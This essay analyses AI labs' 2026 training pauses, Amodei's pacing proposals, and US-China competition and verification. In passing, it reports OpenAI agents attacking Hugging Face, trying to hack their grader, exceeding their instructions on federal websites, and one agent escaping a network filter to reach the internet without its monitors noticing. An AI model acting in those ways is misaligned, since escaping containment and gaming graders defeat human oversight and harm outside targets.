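| OpenAI | July | Training of its frontier models | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face | Before late September |
| OpenAI | September | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | An agent in training had reached the internet | After repairs and further security tests |
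| Anthropic | November | Pretraining of its next frontier model | More time for security and alignment | January 2027 at the earliest |

OpenAI's July halt followed the break-in at Hugging Face. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had also moved resources to safety.

OpenAI's September pause began with a web-search exercise. The agent was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web, but on 20 September it found a gap in the network filter and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI had assumed that the model could not get online and that its monitors would notice if it did. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI stopped that training run, then suspended all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of those models with tools. Hours before the pause became public,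 OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal government websites. Condon reports that the company expects to have to "hit pause" again.

Anthropic's delay is better evidence of voluntary restraint because no incident forced it. Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had put off pretraining by at least six weeks to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance the frontier to alignment and related projects.

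Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable successors, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei calls this a small first step towards limiting recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. If Anthropic trained two such models a year, it would do this research without its newest model for four weeks of the year. The wait applies inside the laboratory, where the danger of losing control of AI begins, whereas DeepSeek's policy mainly covers who may download a finished model.

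Fear of a close Chinese rival did not prevent any of this. R1 was about four months behind the best American models in January 2025, and no American developer is known to have slowed down in response. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was also about four months behind in July 2026, when OpenAI paused for the first time. The difference was that American companies' own models had started to break out of their test environments. These are only two moments, but they suggest that what the companies saw in their own laboratories mattered more than the size of their lead over China.

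This doesn't show that the companies would have accepted a long pause. Lotz notes that both have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage, and they kept that disadvantage small. A delay was also easier for Anthropic than for most companies. In *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Ortutay (2026) reports that it had gone public on 19 November after raising $81 billion, the largest initial share sale on record.

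### What Amodei wrote about China

Amodei once thought a pause made little sense, because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. In a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second is the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He feared that within six to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet.

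He wants outside evaluators to work inside each frontier company with almost the same access as employees, and he committed Anthropic to this immediately. He also wants companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on speed. He writes that some of this coordination is "legally challenging" and would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. He wants democratic governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian ones too, as far as they can verify compliance.

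China limits the plan in two ways. Amodei would let democracies slow down by no more than their lead. He would also require any international agreement to be either highly verifiable or so narrow that cheating would not be catastrophic, according to The Patriot Post's summary.

In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still supports both caution and competition. He calls a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. He wants the United States to hold firm on export controls while it seeks cooperation. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei answers the objection about China by saying that America has other ways to restrain it and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei supports three bills to tighten the controls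 on chips.

Amodei says Anthropic would stop altogether if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In the break-even formula, an equally dangerous rival is no reason to race, so this condition is compatible with his insistence on staying ahead of China. However, his fear of Chinese military domination would still count against stopping.

For everyone else, he proposes a legal rule that would block companies from training or deploying models past certain levels of ability unless safety and security had improved enough. The resulting pause could last much longer than six weeks, because it would end when developers met a standard rather than on a set date. The rule would also bind Anthropic's American competitors, unlike a voluntary delay.

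### Six weeks against eight months

CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. A six-week delay is a little over a sixth of that gap, and about a third of the four-month gap that Epoch AI found between open and closed models in 2026. On the simplest view, Anthropic could delay once and remain well ahead of DeepSeek.

But six weeks is much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk if developers had it before models reach critical levels of ability. A year or two is also longer than the American lead by most estimates, so under his own rule, America could not take that much time alone. This helps to explain why he wants both export controls and pacing. If the controls produced the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for, America could take about as much time as he wants.

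Subtracting six weeks from eight months also leaves out the rest of the American industry. OpenAI and Google can carry on while Anthropic waits, so the American lead over China shrinks only if Anthropic's next model would have been the best. The more immediate risk is that Anthropic falls behind its American competitors. This is another reason to think that domestic rivals limit a company's restraint more than DeepSeek does.

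The subtraction also compares the gap CAISI measured between released models with Anthropic's delay to one stage of work on a model that doesn't exist yet. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) reports that the delay doesn't cover all of the company's research and development. Researchers can keep testing ideas on smaller models, so the release may slip by less than six weeks. It could also slip by more, because the delay comes with the transfer of over 100 people.

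A single delay need not reduce the lead permanently. In Gan's model, the lead grows back once the leader returns to full speed. With an initial lead of eight months and diffusion as strong as Gan assumes, the leader would regain half of the lost lead in about seven months. Repeated delays reduce the lead more because each one would begin before the lead had fully recovered.

*America First*, an essay on a possible American slowdown, suggests that if Chinese releases depend on what American models can publicly do, American companies could slow down together and keep their lead without waiting for a global agreement. The essay calls this speculation and proposes measuring how much of each foreign release derives from American models.

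In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that a lead of a few months in research is a minor advantage compared with America's ninefold lead in computing power. He estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart, which would make its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The American company could then work at a little over half speed and still keep pace.

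The best Chinese models stayed about seven months behind American ones on average from 2023 to 2025. If American companies had been doing research 1.9 times as fast, and nothing else mattered, their lead should have grown steadily. Either the extra chips sped up research less than Parrack estimates, or Chinese companies made up the difference by learning from American ones.

If they made it up by learning, nearly half of their progress came from diffusion, compared with four-fifths in Gan's example. An eight-month lead would then last about 11 months if American development stopped completely, rather than about 16. After a six-week delay, recovering half of the lost lead would take about a year.

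Parrack also thinks a slower pace may lose no time if it prevents accidents. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already set OpenAI back by weeks to months, and the company had warned more than 100 organisations about misbehaving agents. This is a good argument for fixing known weaknesses before the next training run. It is less convincing for a pause of a year or two, which would last longer than the setbacks it might prevent.

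Better security can also protect a lead. Parrack warns that China could take much or all of the American lead overnight by stealing a model's weights. Suppose a theft would erase an eight-month lead, and the delay shortens that lead by six weeks. If the extra security work lowered the chance of theft by 18 percentage points, the expected lead would be no shorter than without the delay. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether six weeks of work could achieve that, and a thief might steal the weights of another American company's model instead.

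Most proposed safety rules are much less demanding than a pause. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would shift the race by perhaps 1% or 2%, compared with America's tenfold advantage in computing power. The estimate is rough and doesn't cover a complete halt. The essay notes that most people who want a halt want it to be mutual, and that the campaign group Pause AI wants a treaty that includes China.

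### Objections in the West

Elliot Leavy, a writer for the British website UnHerd, argues in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026) that Amodei had already conceded too much. Leavy thinks a country can win the AI race by reaching superintelligence first or by owning the open models on which everyone else builds, and that Amodei's plan threatens both. He is right that the plan fits badly with open weights, since Amodei wants developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model. But his evidence of China's lead is that people downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models three billion times in six months, which shows that the models are popular but is weak evidence of who would build a dangerous system first.

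Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, objects to companies setting the pace at all. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he accepts that Amodei's concern is sincere but says that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, and that Anthropic can change them whenever they get in its way. Amodei compares his embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines.

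He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If Anthropic's investors pay them well, they depend on the company they are supposed to judge, but if they earn a fifth as much as the engineers working beside them, they will eventually apply for jobs at the company. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at its client Enron.

The November delay partly answers Karpf, because Anthropic accepted a disadvantage that no law imposed. It doesn't meet his main objection, since Anthropic chose how long to wait and can decide for itself whether the extra work was enough, just as OpenAI judged when it was safe to resume. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed in September, calls for steps similar to Amodei's evaluators, but it too is voluntary. In November, Amodei moved closer to Karpf's position by proposing a law that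 would require outside testing and embedded evaluators.

### Beijing's reply

China's commerce ministry called the September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Global Times, a state-owned newspaper, gathered three Chinese researchers to criticise it. Xiang Ligang, who comments on telecoms and technology policy, said that Amodei wants China's cooperation while trying to hold China back and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models.

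Xiang describes Amodei's plan fairly. Amodei wants export controls and cooperation at the same time, and presents them as parts of one strategy. Whether they work together depends on what China expects to get in return.

Qi reported that the newspaper's experts also claimed that Americans share the aim of containing China whether or not they want to slow down. This overlooks that OpenAI halted its own training because its agents had misbehaved, and the halt did nothing to hold China back.

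### Bargaining for a mutual slowdown

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) try to reconcile controls with cooperation. They accept that China will never agree to a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. They propose that the United States threaten to throttle China's AI development to obtain a deal under which both countries slow down. China would be better off under that deal than if the United States carried out the threat.

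Chip controls are the obvious way to carry out such a threat, but their record is discouraging. A threat works only if the other side wants what it could lose, and Beijing turned away most of the H200s it could have bought. China may have valued access to rented chips abroad more. Washington restricted that access in November without asking for a safety commitment in return, so it could now offer only to lift the restriction. China might also doubt that the United States would keep a bargain after reversing its chip policy twice in twenty months.

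Each country would also have to check that the other was slowing down. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes sending human auditors to monitor entire laboratories, and argues that they could detect forbidden training runs and research fairly easily. The idea resembles Amodei's embedded evaluators, so American companies could try it at home first. But the United States and China would each have to admit auditors chosen or approved by their main competitor, who would see the research that each side most wants to protect. Auditors could also miss an undeclared laboratory.

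### What Trump and Xi agreed

The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reports that fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda before Xi visited Washington in September 2026. The think tank also warned in its headline against counting the two men out, which proved a reasonable forecast. Condon reports that they agreed to share information about AI dangers and coordinate safety efforts. The United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, which Amodei welcomes as a hotline in his November essay. Within days of the meeting, Trump refused to slow AI development.

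The US and Chinese leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump spoke of a need for "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China's account said that AI should remain "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. But Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

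| Subject | What officials announced | Form |
|---|---|---|
| AI incidents | A channel for reporting them | US announcement, September |
| Further talks | A regular dialogue on AI | US announcement, September |
| Guardrails | A shared view that some are needed | Trump's remarks, November |
| Military decisions | Humans must always take part | Bessent's remarks, November |

None of these announcements limits the training of more powerful models or provides for inspections. A reporting channel could still be useful if an agent escaped from a laboratory in one country and attacked computers in the other. A quick warning would help the victims and make them less likely to mistake an accident for a deliberate attack. But that warning depends on companies noticing the escape and telling their governments, and OpenAI's September pause began with an agent getting online through a gap the company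 had not known about.
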